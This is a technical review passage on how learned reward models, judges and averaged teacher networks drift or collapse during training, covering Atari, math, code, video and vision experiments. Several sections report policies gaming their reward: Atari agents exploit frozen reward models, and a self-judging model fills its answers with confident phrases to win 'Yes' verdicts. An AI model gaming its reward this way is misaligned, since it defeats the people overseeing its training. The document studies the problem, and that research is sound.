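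A frozen reward model can fail even if it was trained on labels from a whole training run. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement over joint training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score fell sharply.

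During joint training, an exploit starts to appear in the clips once the policy uses it often enough, and labellers can then mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With joint training, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. The policy can therefore exploit the reward model until new labels correct it.

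Most of these labels also came from a program that knew the true score. Human labels did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death, which the game score doesn't. When they tried to encourage promising exploration, they sometimes trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. New labels keep a reward model close to the labeller's judgement, which may differ from what the designers want.

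### Labels from a program that checks answers

In mathematics, a program can provide labels at every step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small language models to solve mathematical problems. Their reward model reads the question, a reference answer and a proposed solution, and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. After each update of the policy, the reward model trains on pairs of solutions made in two steps:

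1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. A checking program compares their final answers with the reference answer, and one of the solutions it accepts becomes the correct example.
2. An assistant language model, which starts as a copy of the untrained policy, rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. The program checks the result, and the assistant tries again if the answer still passes.

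The reward model then learns to score the first solution above the second. It skips any problem for which the procedure yields no valid pair.

Manufacturing the wrong examples is more reliable than using solutions the program rejects, because many of those are correct. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions the program accepted were correct (96%). But it also rejected 204 correct solutions, 28% of all its rejections, often because it could not read the answer's format.

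With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its training reward rose towards 1.0. With the retrained reward model, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The size of the collapse is uncertain because the results table lists only 29.70% on MATH500 for the fixed-reward run. Accuracy may have kept falling, but Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table also lists that run's average over five problem sets as 38.91%, but the five scores average 29.17%. There is little doubt that a collapse occurred, since a second policy, based on a Llama model, also ended up worse than before training.

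A policy trained directly on the checking program's verdicts, without a learned reward model, reached 57.55%. Retraining the reward model avoided the collapse but improved on that score by only half a percentage point. The stability comes from the reference answers. The KL penalty does not explain it because, as the algorithm is written, the penalty is measured against the policy at the start of the same iteration, which moves as the policy is trained.

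The retrained reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed at about 89.7%, close to the original's 89.42%, although the policy had badly exploited one of the two models. A test of fidelity over time therefore also needs examples of what the current policy produces.

### A judge that learns faster than the generator

Cooper trains its reward model for one round per policy update, while CoRe, a method for video generators, updates its reward model more often than the generator. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, using a small network called the *reward head* to score partly finished videos. They updated the reward head five to ten times for every update of the generator.

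A head updated this quickly could settle on whatever standard suits the current generator. CoRe ties it to real videos through two comparisons. The head learns to score good real videos above generated ones, and above poor real ones, such as those with unstable motion. The second comparison doesn't involve the generator's output, so the head can still learn about quality from it when generated videos become hard to distinguish from real ones.

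The head's inputs are less stable, because they are internal features of the generator and change whenever it trains. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about an "immutable" cost. CoRe also trains the generator on real videos, which slows the change in these features but doesn't stop it.

With a fixed reward head, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with substantial motion fell from 68% to 28%. In some experiments, retraining the head only postponed a similar failure. At a generator learning rate of 0.000005, 84% of the videos had substantial motion at step 350, but only 17% did at step 450. At 0.000002, the share was 90% at step 300, 78% at step 400 and 19% at step 750.

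The head in these runs was fast and had labels from real videos, but this was not enough because the generator's objective was at fault. The objective set a target score of 0.9, while the head gave both real and generated videos about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so the reward pushed it at every step. CoRe's final objective removes the push once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps. After 100 more steps from the same checkpoint, 69% of the videos had substantial motion with this objective, compared with 57% under the old one. Adding a pull towards the features of the matching real video raised the share to between 82% and 85%.

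Averaging the generator's parameters may have only delayed the loss of motion in its videos. In a run that resumed at step 300, 58% of the averaged generator's videos had substantial motion at step 400, compared with 47% for the ordinary generator. But with the reported momentum of 0.99, the averaged copy would still have 37% of its weight on the step-300 parameters, which produced videos with a great deal of motion.

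There is little evidence that CoRe itself is stable. In the main results it averages 84.05 on six measures of video quality, against 81.38 for the original generator, but the two runs of the full method in the appendix average 81.0 and 81.4. The final objective was also run for only about 100 generator steps, and one of the failed runs looked excellent after 100 steps but had collapsed by step 550.

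### When policy and judge share parameters

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested CoRe, a design that uses one set of trainable parameters both to write programs and to learn to judge them. The reward head also has some parameters of its own. They froze a three-billion-parameter code model and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total.

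The reward came from running each program against unit tests, so errors in a learned judge could not affect it. In the baseline, the adapter trained only on this reward. In the other condition, it also trained on two tasks made from its own test results: choosing the better of two programs and repairing a failed one. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison. The correct programs for repair came from the model's own successful attempts or, if there were none, from the dataset.

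Both conditions trained on 311 programming problems. HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, tested whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

| Measure | Baseline, iteration 5 | With extra tasks, iteration 5 | With extra tasks, iteration 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Average length of solutions in training (tokens) | about 180 | 95 | 86 |
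| Training programs that passed | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval, first attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |

With the extra tasks, the adapter moved about 34 times as far from the original model as it did in the baseline, measured by KL divergence, and the average solution shrank from 185 tokens in the first iteration to 86 in the sixth. The pass rate in training rose to its highest level, while the HumanEval score stayed below the original model's 79.6%. Repair didn't improve either. The trained model fixed 3 of 36 failed programs at the end, compared with 4 of 34 for the original.

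Batjargal and Tomuro attribute the drift to the shared adapter, which training pulls towards very different kinds of output, such as single-token answers for comparisons. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The gap on HumanEval at iteration 5 is about four problems, from one run per condition. The extra tasks also meant extra updates, and no baseline received the same number. The study didn't report how well the model judged programs, so it provides evidence that the policy drifted but doesn't show whether the judge changed.

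An earlier, shorter trial weighted the extra tasks five times as heavily as the main run did, with a third of the KL penalty, and reached a divergence of 0.094 after three iterations on 200 problems. The main run took six iterations on 311 problems to reach 0.096. Several settings changed at once, but the main run's gentler settings seem to have delayed the divergence rather than limited it. The KL penalty was a true anchor because it was measured against the frozen original model, but it was too weak to hold the policy in place. It also applied only to the reward phase of each iteration, not to the training on the extra tasks.

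*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses a model's own judgement as its reward. A four-billion-parameter model solves a grade-school mathematics problem, then reads its solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Since the judge uses the policy's current parameters, the two change at the same rate.

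Accuracy rose at first from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In the comparison of judges, freezing the judge at its starting parameters made little difference to accuracy, and accuracy eventually declined under two other frozen models as well. An averaged copy of the policy, used as the judge, would fall between the live and frozen versions. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of the live judge and three frozen models from different families, none of which had access to the correct answers. This made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the late collapse, because the policy found patterns of reasoning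 that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge the true answers to a few problems was much more effective. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also help explain why so few are enough. Training compares solutions to the same problem by the difference in their rewards. If the policy has learned to get a "Yes" probability of 95% to 99% for everything, the rewards for an ordinary problem differ by at most 0.04. With the true answer in the prompt, the judge might give a right solution 99% and a wrong one 0.1%, a difference of 6.9. One such problem would then outweigh 99 ordinary ones, whose differences add up to at most about 4.1.

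### Does independent information matter more than speed?

Taken together, these experiments suggest that a judge's source of information matters more than its update rate.

| Experiment | Speed of the judge | Independent information during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen | Zero | None | Exploited in three of nine games |
| Ibarz and colleagues, joint training | Retrained at intervals | Mostly labels based on game scores | Temporary drops only |
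| Hong and colleagues, fixed | Zero | Reference answers, but no new labels | Collapse |
| Hong and colleagues, retrained | Once per policy update | Reference answers and new labels | No collapse |
| Su and colleagues, target of 0.9 | Faster than the generator | Real videos | Collapse |
| Su and colleagues, final objective | Faster than the generator | Real videos | No collapse in a short run |
| Rentschler and Roberts, self-evaluation | Same as the policy | None | Late collapse |
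| Rentschler and Roberts, 10% true answers | Same as the policy | True answers | Stable |

Judges failed when they were fixed, when they were updated as fast as the policy, and when they were updated faster. The fixed judge in Cooper failed even though it had a reference answer for every problem, so the information a judge receives has to correct its mistakes about what the policy now does.

A small extension of the linear model shows why speed might matter less. Let e be the amount by which the judge overrates some trick. Suppose a share p of its training labels are independent and correct, and the rest repeat its current score plus a small bias δ. With an update rate of ε, each step gives

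e ← e + ε·[(1 − p)·δ − p·e]

If p is zero, e grows by εδ at every step without limit. Otherwise it settles at

e = δ·(1 − p)/p

For δ = 0.01 this is 0.09 when 10% of the labels are independent and 0.99 when 1% are. As with the anchored slow copy, the update rate affects only how quickly the error approaches this value. At p = 0.1 the error covers half the distance to it in about 6,900 steps for ε = 0.001 and 69,000 for ε = 0.0001. The model assumes that the independent labels cover the trick, which the early labels in Pong did not. It also leaves out the policy, which can score well by using a trick for a long time if the judge's error shrinks slowly.

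The collapse in CoRe with a target of 0.9 is evidence against the strongest version of this reading. The judge had independent labels throughout, and changing the generator's objective determined whether training collapsed. The real videos may have contained too little information about the generator's particular faults, but the claim can't be tested if every collapse counts as proof that the labels were inadequate.

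A fair test would vary the source of the reward model's labels and its learning rate separately, which none of these studies did. Cooper would be a convenient setting for this test. Researchers could train its reward model on the checking program's labels in some runs and on its own verdicts in others, use several learning rates for each, and continue well past the point where the version with a fixed reward model collapsed. If the information in the labels matters more than the learning rate, reward models trained on their own verdicts should fail at every rate, though later at slower ones, while those trained on the program's labels should hold up over a wide range of rates. This reading would be wrong if a slowly updated reward model trained on its own verdicts levelled off with the policy's accuracy intact, or if reward models with good labels worked only within a narrow range of rates.

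Even a clear result would leave a practical problem, because engineers most need a learned reward model for things like a tidy room or a helpful answer. The independent labels for these have to come from people, who may miss problems such as mess hidden under a rug. The language models that collapsed or drifted had at most four billion parameters and were solving mathematics problems or writing programs. Reference answers or unit tests can settle what is correct in those tasks, so engineers can often do without a learned reward model, as the result from Cooper's checking program shows.

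## Averaged teachers in self-supervised vision

Some of the most successful methods in computer vision use *self-distillation*, in which a network learns about images without labels by matching the output of a slow copy of itself. Gradient descent trains only the network, called the student. The slow copy, called the teacher, is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights. This is much like a judge learning only from its own verdicts, with nothing else to correct it. Researchers have removed the averaging and the other parts of these methods one at a time, so it is fairly clear what the slow updates do.

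### A perfect score with nothing learned

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced, makes two random views of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours. The student turns one view into a list of numbers, and the teacher does the same with the other. On the student's side, a small extra network called the *predictor* tries to predict the teacher's list from the student's. Training minimises

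loss = 2 − 2·cos(prediction, teacher's output)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way. Gradient descent adjusts the student and the predictor but treats the teacher's output as a constant, a rule known as *stop-gradient*. To predict well, the student should ignore the crop and the colours and encode what the views share, such as the dog in both of them.

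The two networks can reach zero loss more easily by giving the same constant output for every picture, because each prediction is then exactly right. This is called *collapse*. A collapsed teacher is smooth and has converged, but its output contains no information about the picture.

An example with one weight shows why training might drift that way. Suppose a view is a single number, and random cropping and recolouring account for a tenth of its variance. The student multiplies its view by w, and the teacher multiplies another view of the same picture by w̄. Because of the noise in its view, the student best matches the teacher's output when w = 0.9w̄. The teacher then moves towards the student, the best w falls again, and both weights shrink to zero. If the student always fits its target fully, the teacher's weight halves in about 690 steps at an update rate of 0.01 and about 6,900 steps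 at 0.001. The decline stops only if the teacher is frozen, in which case the student's weight stays at 0.9 times the teacher's.

A predictor that multiplies the student's output by p changes this. Once p has adjusted so that pw = 0.9w̄, changing w can't reduce the error any further. The predictor has taken over the caution, and nothing pushes w down. (BYOL compares only directions, so its outputs can't collapse by shrinking in this way. But Grill and colleagues report that a version without this normalisation performs almost as well.)

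### BYOL with faster and slower teachers

To find out how slowly the teacher should update, Grill and colleagues trained BYOL for 300 passes through ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then froze the student and trained a linear classifier on its features. Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The table lists the starting momentum, which rose towards 1 during training in the three averaged runs.

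| Teacher | Starting momentum | Lag at the start (steps) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, never updated | 1 | – | 18.8% |
| Averaged | 0.999 | 999 | 69.8% |
| Averaged | 0.99 | 99 | 72.5% |
| Averaged | 0.9 | 9 | 68.4% |
| Copied from the student at every step | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The random teacher's own features gave only 1.4%, so the first row shows that a student can become much better than a frozen teacher. Grill and colleagues started from this result and reasoned that the improved student could serve as the next teacher, and so on. A teacher that is never updated prevents this repeated improvement.

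Averaging the teacher seems to help prevent collapse, as the last row suggests, but it was neither sufficient nor always necessary. An averaged teacher without a predictor gave 0.2%. With an exact copy as the teacher, raising only the predictor's learning rate gave 66.5%, and computing the best linear predictor afresh for each batch gave 52.5%. Grill and colleagues infer that the averaged teacher may help mainly by changing slowly enough for the predictor to stay close to optimal.

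This is the two-timescale argument again, except that here the predictor has to adjust quickly enough. The one-weight example behaves similarly when the teacher is an exact copy of the student. If w and p both start at 1 and take small steps, w settles at 0.9 when the student and predictor learn at the same rate, and at 0.99 when the predictor learns ten times as fast. When the predictor learns at a tenth of the student's rate, w falls to zero before p has adjusted. Averaging the teacher would only delay that collapse in the example, but in BYOL it raised accuracy from 0.3% to 72.5%. Either the example leaves out something that matters in a large network, or the real runs ended before a delayed collapse.

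### Doing without the average

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the averaging. Their method, SimSiam, processes both views with the same network, then applies a predictor to one output and a stop-gradient to the other. It reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 passes through ImageNet. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became constant and accuracy was 0.1%. Removing the predictor had the same effect. A predictor with fixed random parameters gave 1.5%, but the loss stayed high in that run, so training had failed in a different way.

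Without the stop-gradient in the one-weight example, training can lower the error by shrinking both sides of the comparison at once, and a predictor can't prevent this.

Averaging still seems to improve the features. In Chen and He's own runs, SimSiam led BYOL by 68.1% to 66.5% after 100 passes, but BYOL led by 74.3% to 71.3% after 800. The methods differ in other details, so the average may not account for the whole gap.

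In one test, Chen and He replaced the predictor with a running average of the network's outputs for each picture, with a momentum of 0.8, and trained the network towards that average. This reached 55.0% accuracy. The method averages outputs over different views of a picture, whereas BYOL averages parameters over time. Chen and He suggest that a predictor normally averages over views.

The SimSiam paper doesn't claim to know why the method avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes it to a part of the gradient that pushes the outputs away from their mean. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) argues that the averaged teacher helps BYOL avoid collapse, because BYOL does so with a slower-learning predictor than SimSiam needs. This is compatible with SimSiam working without an averaged teacher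 if averaging the teacher and raising the predictor's learning rate are two ways of giving the predictor enough time to learn.

### Centring and sharpening in DINO

DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has no predictor. The student and the teacher each turn a view into probabilities over a large number of output dimensions, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The outputs can collapse either by giving one dimension all the probability for every picture or by giving all dimensions equal shares.

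Two operations on the teacher's outputs counteract these outcomes. *Centring* subtracts a running average of the outputs over many pictures, so a dimension that is high for every picture no longer dominates. *Sharpening* divides the outputs by a small number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If two outputs differ by 0.1, a temperature of 0.04 makes the higher one 12 times as likely, whereas the student's temperature of 0.1 makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Training therefore pushes the student to produce more concentrated probabilities.

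Sharpening and centring each encourage the collapse that the other prevents. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) recounts that the teacher's probabilities concentrated almost completely with sharpening alone and became uniform with centring alone. In both cases the difference between student and teacher fell to nearly zero, so their close agreement was a sign of collapse.

DINO also needs some delay, because training failed to converge when the teacher was a copy of the current student. The delay need not come from averaging, since a teacher frozen for a whole pass through the data and then replaced worked surprisingly well. The averaged teacher worked best. It was more accurate than the student throughout training, probably because averaging removes some of the noise in recent updates.

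In these methods, the slow copy supplies better targets and gives the other parts time to adjust. The main protection against collapse is the predictor with its stop-gradient, or centring with sharpening. In DINO, centring and sharpening prevent collapse only when the teacher is delayed.

### How slow is a momentum of 0.99?

A teacher's momentum is defined per training step, but engineers can change how much learning happens in a step. They often process more pictures at once, in larger batches, and raise the learning rate to match. Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, worked out what should happen to the momentum. If the batch is κ times as large, one step replaces κ of the old ones. Over κ steps the old EMA would have kept a weight of m^κ on the old teacher, so the new momentum should be

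m_new = m^κ

With a momentum of 0.99 and batches of 4,096 pictures, the teacher lags by 99 steps, or about 400,000 pictures. With batches of 32,768, κ is 8 and the rule lowers the momentum to 0.923, which keeps the lag at about 390,000 pictures. Leaving the momentum at 0.99 would raise the lag to 3.2 million pictures.

Busbridge and colleagues proved the rule in the limit of small learning rates and tested it on BYOL. With the rule, and with small batches for the first 60 passes, training with batches of 24,576 matched the original run. At 32,768 it no longer matched, but accuracy fell by only 1.6% with the rule, compared with 44.56% without it. The runs without the rule had the slower teacher, so a slower teacher can greatly reduce accuracy. Sometimes starting with small batches was enough by itself to preserve the final accuracy.

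They describe DINO as a worse case, citing earlier work by Koppula and colleagues in which it could not scale beyond batches of 1,024. This doesn't establish that the teacher's momentum caused the limit. DINOv3, a much larger successor, later trained with batches of 4,096. It also replaced centring with a procedure that spreads the pictures in a batch evenly over the output dimensions.

### Better at pictures, worse at patches

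DINOv3 avoided total collapse but still lost something during training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters for a million steps, mostly on 1.7 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. The network divides each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces one list of features for the whole picture and another for each patch. The image-level features help recognise that a picture shows a dog, and the patch features help find the dog's outline.

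Training used an image-level objective from DINO and a patch-level objective from iBOT, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. The teacher was an EMA of the student, with constant momentum.

Classification accuracy rose throughout training. Segmentation, which assigns each part of a picture to a category, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's features resembled those of nearby patches on the same object, but by 600,000 steps they also resembled those of many unrelated patches. The patch features had become more like the features of the whole picture, which Siméoni and colleagues attribute to the image-level objective gradually dominating the patch-level one.

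A slow teacher could not prevent this because it followed the student. Even at a momentum of 0.9999, a teacher would lag by only about 10,000 steps, and the decline lasted 800,000. Classification results improved steadily during the decline, so an engineer who watched only those would have missed it.

### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues' remedy was to bring back an old teacher. They took a checkpoint of the EMA teacher from early in training, when its patch features were still good, and added a loss that pulls the student towards it. They did not want to undo everything the student had learned since, so the loss compares only how similar the patches are to one another:

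L = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S is a table with one row of student features per patch, each row scaled to length 1, and X_G is the same table for the old teacher. Multiplying a table by its transpose gives its *Gram matrix*, which here contains the cosine between the features of every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 256 patches, so each matrix has 65,536 entries.

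Suppose there are three patches, two showing a dog and one showing grass. The old teacher gives the dog patches a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the grass. If the student also gives 0.9 for the dog patches but 0.5 for each dog patch with the grass, the two dog-grass pairs are each off by 0.4. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64.

A Gram loss constrains only the relations between patches, so the features can still change. If training swaps the information in the seventh and twelfth numbers of every patch, the cosines between patches stay the same, and so does the loss. A Gram loss therefore wouldn't solve the problem Byrnes raised with an immutable cost, because a fixed formula that uses the seventh number would measure something different after the swap.

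Siméoni and colleagues began the anchoring after a million steps, for efficiency, and it still repaired badly degraded features. Segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 steps. The segmentation score is the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions on the ADE20k dataset. The researchers improved the reference further by giving the old teacher images at twice the usual resolution and shrinking its feature maps to the size of the student's.

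| Old teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improved by 5.4 points, while classification fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points. About 2 of the 5.4 points came from the higher resolution. Taking the reference from step 100,000 or step 200,000 made little difference, but a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 was harmful because its patch features had already deteriorated.

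Siméoni and colleagues started with the early checkpoint as the reference, then replaced the reference with the current EMA teacher every 10,000 steps. In the linear model, each such reset lets a persistent push move the reference a little further. Segmentation still improved after the replacements, probably because each new reference had already learned from the one before. But after the first replacement, the loss no longer depends directly on the early checkpoint, so these gains don't guarantee that the patch features wouldn't degrade over a much longer run.

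Siméoni and colleagues later trained smaller networks to imitate the finished model, which they kept frozen as the teacher. They saw no patch-level decline, even without the Gram loss. This is limited evidence for freezing, because the teacher's patch features had already been repaired. The students also had at most 0.8 billion parameters, and the original decline appeared only in models larger than about 0.3 billion.

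### An anchor preserves what it already has

Gram anchoring helps some patch features more than others. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested it on two smaller networks, ViT-B (about 86 million parameters) and ViT-L (about 300 million). They trained each on ImageNet for 300 passes with both the DINO and iBOT objectives, and added the Gram loss from pass 260. The first reference was either an earlier checkpoint of the same model or one from a model trained without iBOT. Either way, the current EMA teacher replaced it at passes 270, 280 and 290.

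In ViT-B, anchoring mainly made patches easier to match between views. One test measured how often patches from a small crop most resembled patches from the right region of the original picture. Accuracy was 24.8% without anchoring, 30.1% with the model's own checkpoint as the reference and 40.8% with the checkpoint trained without iBOT. Scores for tracking objects in video rose in the same order, from 55.5 to 57.6 and 61.4.

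The results differed for the larger network, ViT-L. Anchoring it to its own checkpoint improved segmentation and object detection but made tracking worse. Anchoring it to the model without iBOT improved tracking and made colours and textures easier to recover from the patch features, but it lowered accuracy on the patch-matching test and made segmentation and detection somewhat worse.

Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor preserves what its teacher represents well and can't supply information the teacher lacks. Training without iBOT gave better matching between views in the smaller networks and left more recoverable colour and texture in the final layer of the larger ones. The gains from that reference followed the same pattern. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, and the networks are far smaller than DINOv3. But the result shows that the first reference can have a lasting effect,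 because the two versions differed only in the reference they used during ten of the 300 passes.

This makes the choice of checkpoint a design decision for anyone who wants to anchor a reward model or a cost. An early checkpoint avoids later drift, but it may have weaknesses the designers haven't tested for.

### A teacher that never moves

BYOL's frozen teacher did badly because it was random. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, tried a frozen teacher that had first learned something useful. They started from V-JEPA, a method for video based on the architecture in LeCun's position paper. Its student sees part of a video and predicts the features that an EMA teacher computes for the hidden part. Their version, SALT, has two stages:

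1. The teacher learns to reconstruct the pixels in the hidden parts of videos. It can't succeed by giving a constant output, because the pixels differ from one video to the next.
2. The teacher is then frozen, and a new student learns to predict its features for the hidden parts.

The targets in the second stage never move, so the student and the teacher can't collapse together.

Li and colleagues compared SALT with V-JEPA 2, the current version of the EMA method, on the same 3.6 million videos for 240,000 steps in total. In SALT, the teacher trained for 80,000 of those steps and the student for 160,000. With networks of 300 million parameters, SALT's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 2.3% higher. Steps are only a rough measure of computation, but SALT also used less computation by a separate estimate that included the teacher's training. The table shows their results on Something-Something,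 which tests the recognition of motion, and Kinetics, which depends more on appearance.

| Method and student size | Training videos | Relative compute | Something-Something | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million | 3.6 million | 1.4 | 68.2% | 83.8% |
| SALT, 300 million | 3.6 million | 1.2 | 74.9% | 85.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, 600 million | 3.6 million | 2.6 | 73.4% | 84.6% |
| SALT, 600 million | 3.6 million | 1.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% |
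| V-JEPA 2, 300 million | 22 million | 1.9 | 73.7% | 85.1% |

With the larger dataset that its developers used (last row), V-JEPA 2 came within 1.2 points of SALT on motion and 0.3 on appearance, so much of the large gap in the first two rows may reflect how V-JEPA 2 performs with less data. Even so, SALT matched V-JEPA 2 without a moving teacher.

The frozen teacher did not need to be especially good. In a test of teachers trained on six different datasets, every student outperformed its teacher. A teacher with 300 million parameters was enough to train a student with 2 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the computation should go to the student.

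Freezing the teacher also made the training loss a good predictor of later accuracy. Across checkpoints of students with the same teacher, the loss accounted for about 95% of the variation. With a moving teacher, the loss can fall because the student has improved or because the teacher has become easier to match. In a collapse, the loss reaches its minimum even though the features are useless.

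## Averaged teachers in language-model training

SALT's frozen teacher matched a moving one on video, but results on whether to freeze the teacher are mixed for language models. In 2026 several groups trained language models by *on-policy self-distillation*, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to answer as if it had that information. The teacher can use the student's current parameters, an EMA of them, or the frozen parameters of the starting model. The averaged teacher did best in one comparison and worst in two others.

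### One model with two prompts

Suppose a model has to turn the request "What will the weather be in Oslo tomorrow?" into a command for a weather program. For each request, training goes through these steps:

1. The student receives the request and the program's documentation, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same request with a correct example answer. It writes nothing, but computes its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in the student's answer.
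3. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which it treats as constants.
4. If the teacher is an EMA, its parameters move slightly towards the student's.

"On-policy" refers to step 1. The student trains on its own answers, including its mistakes, instead of on text that someone else wrote.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version SDFT. They show that, at each update, matching the teacher is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

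r = log P(answer | request, example) − log P(answer | request)

The reward is the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for an answer, given the example, and the current student's probability without it. If these are 8% and 2%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. The teacher therefore acts as a reward model, and it is the designated component in these systems. Any change in the teacher changes the student's reward for the same answer.

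SDFT depends on how much an example in the prompt helps the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters, solved 42% of a set of tool-use requests without an example and 100% with a matching one. Smaller models make less use of examples. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but better by four points with seven billion parameters and seven points with 14 billion.

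Some behaviour that suits the teacher is wrong for the student. A teacher with a text in its prompt might begin an answer with "Based on the text", and students sometimes learned to do the same when their own prompt contained no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they call a heuristic fix. A similar problem with the teacher's confidence is more serious.

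### Live, averaged and frozen teachers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared a frozen teacher, a live teacher and an EMA teacher. The frozen teacher kept training stable but consistently gave weaker results, which they attribute to its not reflecting what the student had learned. Training diverged with the live teacher, which shares the student's current parameters. They explain that small random changes in token probabilities can grow quickly when the student's changes feed straight back into its targets. The EMA teacher smoothed out those changes and gave the best final performance.

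They chose the EMA's update rate from 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. These rates are fast for runs of this length. After 100 updates, the starting model's weight in the teacher is 37% at a rate of 0.01 and 0.6% at 0.05.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a frozen teacher worked better than an EMA teacher in SDPO. This method, by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues, puts a correct solution or feedback from the environment in the teacher's prompt, and normally uses an EMA teacher with an update rate of 0.05. On mathematics problems, the EMA teacher shortened the student's answers and reduced their accuracy more than a frozen teacher did.

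The frozen teacher was less harmful, but it still lowered the score on AIME24, a set of competition problems not used in training, by about 40%. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded correct final answers, raised that score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the technique to carry a model's safety training from English into other languages. Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Javanese or Swahili. The teacher also receives an English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the original language. The student receives only the original request, and nobody has to write example answers.

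*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) also uses no outside answers. In its method, CANON, the model attempts each problem 32 times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. The teacher's prompt then includes the solution that reached this answer with the highest average token probability.

In the table, an update rate of 0 means a frozen teacher and 1 means a live one. "Default" marks the model a study used unless it named another.

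| Study | Model | Task | Update rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (default) | Not named | 0 | Stable but weaker |
| | | | 0.01 to 0.05 | Stable and best |
| | | | 1 | Diverged |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 0 | AIME24 score down by about 40% |
| | | | 0.05 | Shorter answers and a larger loss |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Safety in ten languages | 0 | 10.0% of attacks succeed; 66.8% on general knowledge |
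| | | | 0.01 | 12.0%; 65.6% |
| | | | 0.02 | 14.7%; 64.6% |
| | | | 0.05 | 35.5%; 58.5% |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (default) | Mathematics without labels | 0 | 72.1% of answers correct |
| | | | 1 | 0.0% |

The live teacher failed in both studies that tried it. The conflict is between the averaged and the frozen teacher.

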